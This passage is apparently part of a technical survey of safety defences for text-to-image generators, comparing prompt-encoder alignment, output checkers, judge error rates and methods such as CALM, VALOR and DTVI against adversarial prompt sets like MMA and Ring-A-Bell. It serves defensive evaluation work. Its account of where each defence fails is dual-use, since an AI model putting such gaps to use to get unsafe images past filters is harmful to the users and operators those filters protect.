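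However, the measure leaves out risky prompts that happened to produce a safe image. The two prompt classifiers flagged 35% to 47% of all requests whose unprotected image was safe. For many of these flagged requests, the text filter would refuse but InGuard would return an edited image, so including them might increase InGuard's advantage.

InGuard saves 50% to 56% of the denoising steps on images that the latent detector stops, so the overall saving depends on how often it stops one. If the detector stopped 4% of the images it checked, the service would save about 2% of its denoising steps. This estimate doesn't count the compute used by the detector or by the editor, which encodes the prompt again for each token it tests.

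### Old test prompts on new generators

The InGuard team also ran earlier sets of sexual prompts on the five generators without any defence. MMA prompts produced pornographic images only 1.2% to 25.5% of the time, whereas Farashah and colleagues had measured 93.2% on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Part of the drop may come from InGuard's judge, which counts only visible genitals or nipples and explicit sexual acts. Ring-A-Bell, which was also tuned on older models, still succeeded 44.8% to 60.3% of the time.

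A low attack success rate on MMA with a new generator may have little to do with the defence. It also doesn't show that the generator is robust, because an attacker could optimise new prompts for it. InGuard's own pornographic prompts are plain descriptions of real photographs, not optimised to defeat a defence, yet on four of the five generators they succeeded more often than any earlier set, with rates of 47.1% to 76.9%. Such descriptions may now be a harder test than many older adversarial prompts.

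### What each kind of defence misses

An encoder-side method cannot act on harm that doesn't come from the text, such as nudity in an uploaded picture. It also has trouble with associations inside the denoiser, like the one that made "japanese body" produce nude images in v1.4. An output check can catch both, provided its training covered that kind of harm. Stable Diffusion's checker, for example, missed two thirds of the images with offensive words drawn in them.

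The two approaches also harm innocent users differently. A false alarm from an output check withholds the whole picture, but pictures that pass are unchanged. Encoder alignment rarely leaves an innocent user without a picture, but it can make many pictures slightly less accurate, as the TIFA losses showed. An operator who sees few complaints about refusals could easily overlook those smaller errors.

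For a borderline request, an encoder-side defence that changes the picture is usually more useful than an output filter that returns a black square. Someone who asks for a beach scene with too little clothing may be content with a picture of people in swimsuits. This advantage disappears if the encoder maps the request to an unrelated target, as DES and Buster can.

Output checks are easier to adjust after release. Liu and colleagues point out that a service can apply different rules to different groups of users, which is impossible once a concept has been removed from the model. Encoder alignment loses this flexibility, but embedding sanitisation keeps it because the operator can vary its strength or switch it off. Neither approach is secure on open models, because a user can delete the checker as easily as replace the encoder.

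### When the judge is wrong

Encoder-side methods depend on output detectors as well, because researchers use these detectors to score them. The effect of detector errors is easy to calculate:

measured rate = u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f

Here u is the true share of unsafe images, m is the share of unsafe images that the detector misses, and f is the share of safe images that it flags. The pair of detectors in the SPQR benchmark missed 11% of unsafe images and flagged 10% of safe ones. These errors make good and bad defences look more alike. A perfect defence would appear to leave 10% of images unsafe, and one that left 5% unsafe would appear to leave about 14%. An unprotected model with a true rate of 90% would have a measured rate of 81%.

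DES and TEA scored around 1% on adversarial prompts, so NudeNet must have raised very few false alarms on their images. A detector with such strict settings may miss more real nudity, which a low false alarm rate does not rule out.

*DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) provides some direct evidence about judge errors. It used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge images from Stable Diffusion v1.5. On sexual I2P prompts, the judge labelled 12% more images unsafe with ESD than with no defence, and 38% more with SafeGen.

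The team then inspected the images behind such results by hand. They judged 45 of 68 to be unsafe for ESD, 12 of 20 for UCE and 20 of 36 for SafeGen, and concluded that the negative results were real. But the other 47 of the 124 images, or 38%, were false alarms. ESD's 12% is a net increase of only about nine images, which errors at that rate could explain. The judge's usual error rate is probably well below 38%, because the team inspected only cases in which the defended model looked worse, and these tend to include more false alarms.

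InGuard reports a check of about 1,000 labels from its judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, in which more than 98% were correct. However, Qwen3.7-Plus also labelled the training data for both InGuard and its rival. Both detectors learned to match the labels of the model that graded them, so their safety rates of about 98% might not hold under a different judge.

### Harm that depends on context

Even an accurate judge may apply a rule that ignores context. InGuard's rule counts any visible blood or skeleton as gore, so a picture of surgery or an anatomy lesson could count as unsafe.

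The same difficulty arises in the text encoder. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) tested the v1.4 encoder by training a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary harmless ones. It flagged 94.5% of unsafe terms it had not seen and only 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, such as "mountain". But it also flagged 27.0% of allowed terms from medicine, combat sports, history, action films and butchery. Two of these terms, "bleeding" and "skinning", also appear in their lists of unsafe terms, so no classifier of single words could get both uses right.

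Park and colleagues argue that one fixed set of harmful directions can't solve this. They measured how widely the unsafe terms spread through the embedding space with the effective rank:

r = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of the variation that lies along direction j. If all the variation lay along one direction, r would be 1, and if it were spread equally over ten, r would be 10. For the 210 unsafe terms together, r was about 187. Removing only a few directions therefore misses many kinds of harm, while removing many also changes the allowed terms nearby.

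Their method, CALM, compares each prompt with pairs of related terms, such as "shooting" and "photography" or "autopsy" and "medical study". For each pair it computes

m = cos(x, u) − cos(x, b)

where x is the prompt's vector, u is the unsafe term's and b is the harmless term's. A positive value means that the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. CALM combines these values into a score for each category of harm and leaves the prompt alone if no score is positive. Otherwise it picks up to three categories and moves only the tokens on their unsafe side, by the smallest amount that brings them across the boundary. It also corrects the early denoising steps.

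On v1.4, CALM lowered the ASR from 79.7% to 7.6% on Ring-A-Bell and from 96.2% to 18.2% on MMA, while CLIPScore on COCO fell only from 31.2 to 30.9. It was less effective on FLUX.1, where the ASR on Ring-A-Bell fell from 73.4% to 43.0%. Across all seven I2P categories on v1.4, CALM lowered the average unsafe rate from 37.8% to 15.9% with Qwen3-VL as the judge, the best result in the comparison. With Gemma 3 as the judge, it was about level with one of the competing methods.

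There is less evidence that CALM handles context better. Park and colleagues show that edits based on matched pairs change harmless embeddings less, and they include example images for allowed prompts. They do not report how often medical or historical prompts produce the right image.

Some prompts are harmful only because they combine things that are acceptable separately. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, give the example of pole dancing, which may be fine at a party but not in a session of congress. Their system, VALOR, flags prompts that contain blocked words or resemble known unsafe phrases. To catch harmful combinations, it also flags prompts that resemble both an entry on a list of sensitive places and one on a list of inappropriate acts. VALOR also analyses grammar to find prohibitions, because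 a generator given "naked running is forbidden" may ignore "forbidden" and draw a naked runner.

An output check may be the weaker defence here. By the team's labels, 63% of the prompts in their test set for social values were unsafe, yet at least 84.9% of the pictures that four unprotected generators made from the set counted as safe. The generators may have failed to draw some of the scenes, but a detector for nudity and violence would also probably not flag a picture of clothed dancers in a parliament, since it contains neither.

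### Combining text-side and image-side defences

DTVI, the method from Tan and colleagues, edits both the prompt embedding and the denoiser's features. On the text side, it subtracts a direction for each category of harm from every row of the embedding, then moves the whole embedding further from unsafe prompts. It caps the total change at 10% of the embedding's size. On the image side, it subtracts similar directions from the cross-attention output at each denoising step. DTVI makes both edits without first checking whether the prompt is harmful.

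The team tested each half separately on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table gives the percentage reduction in unsafe images. FID compares COCO images with those of the unprotected model, which had a CLIPScore of 31.32.

| Parts in use | Sexual I2P | MMA | P4D | Average | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 80.00% | 55.62% | 26.96% | 54.19% | 30.86 | 19.30 |
| Denoiser only | 73.97% | 90.00% | 68.75% | 77.57% | 31.03 | 12.66 |
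| Both | 94.74% | 97.50% | 86.73% | 92.99% | 30.66 | 20.54 |

The two halves seem to miss different images. On the I2P prompts, the text half left 20% of the unsafe images and the denoiser half left 26%. If their failures were independent, the combination would leave about 5.2%, and it actually left 5.3%. On P4D, independent failures would leave 23%, but the combination left only 13%.

DTVI's text half did slightly better than its denoiser edit on ordinary prompts, but it was much weaker on adversarial ones and changed harmless images more. An operator who could run only one half would usually do better with the denoiser edit.

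This does not hold for every design. In a small test of CALM, the ASR was 6.7% with both corrections, 10.0% without the denoiser correction and 28.9% without the text correction. Each trial had only 30 prompts, so the first two figures differ by about one prompt, but the text correction clearly reduced the ASR more than the denoiser correction did.

Combining two text-side safeguards may add nothing. When Qiu and colleagues ran their sanitiser with Safe-CLIP's encoder, the average erasure rate on adversarial prompts fell from 91.7% to 91.3%, and the rate on SneakyPrompt fell from 90.9% to 85.2%. The sanitiser had learned to clean the original encoder's vectors, and Safe-CLIP changes those vectors before the sanitiser receives them. Qiu and colleagues tried eight such combinations, but none included the safety checker, which would be the simplest way to add an output-side defence.

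VALOR ends with an output check. After a language model rewrites a flagged prompt, VALOR generates the picture and runs a safety checker on it. If the picture fails, VALOR adds a phrase requesting a respectful illustration and tries again instead of refusing immediately.

When a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rewrote the prompts, the share of safe images from sexual I2P prompts rose from 67.9% to 92.7% on Stable Diffusion v1.4, from 78.7% to 99.3% on SDXL and from 72.2% to 98.0% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The results depend on the language model. A version with 1.8 billion parameters failed to detect about a third of the prompts in which a prohibition or similar wording could mislead the generator, compared with at most 4% for DeepSeek.

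Rewriting also changes the pictures a good deal. On v1.4, their perceptual distance from the originals was 0.83, where identical images score zero. Some change is necessary when the original is unsafe, so this figure alone can't show how much of the user's request Zhao and colleagues preserved.
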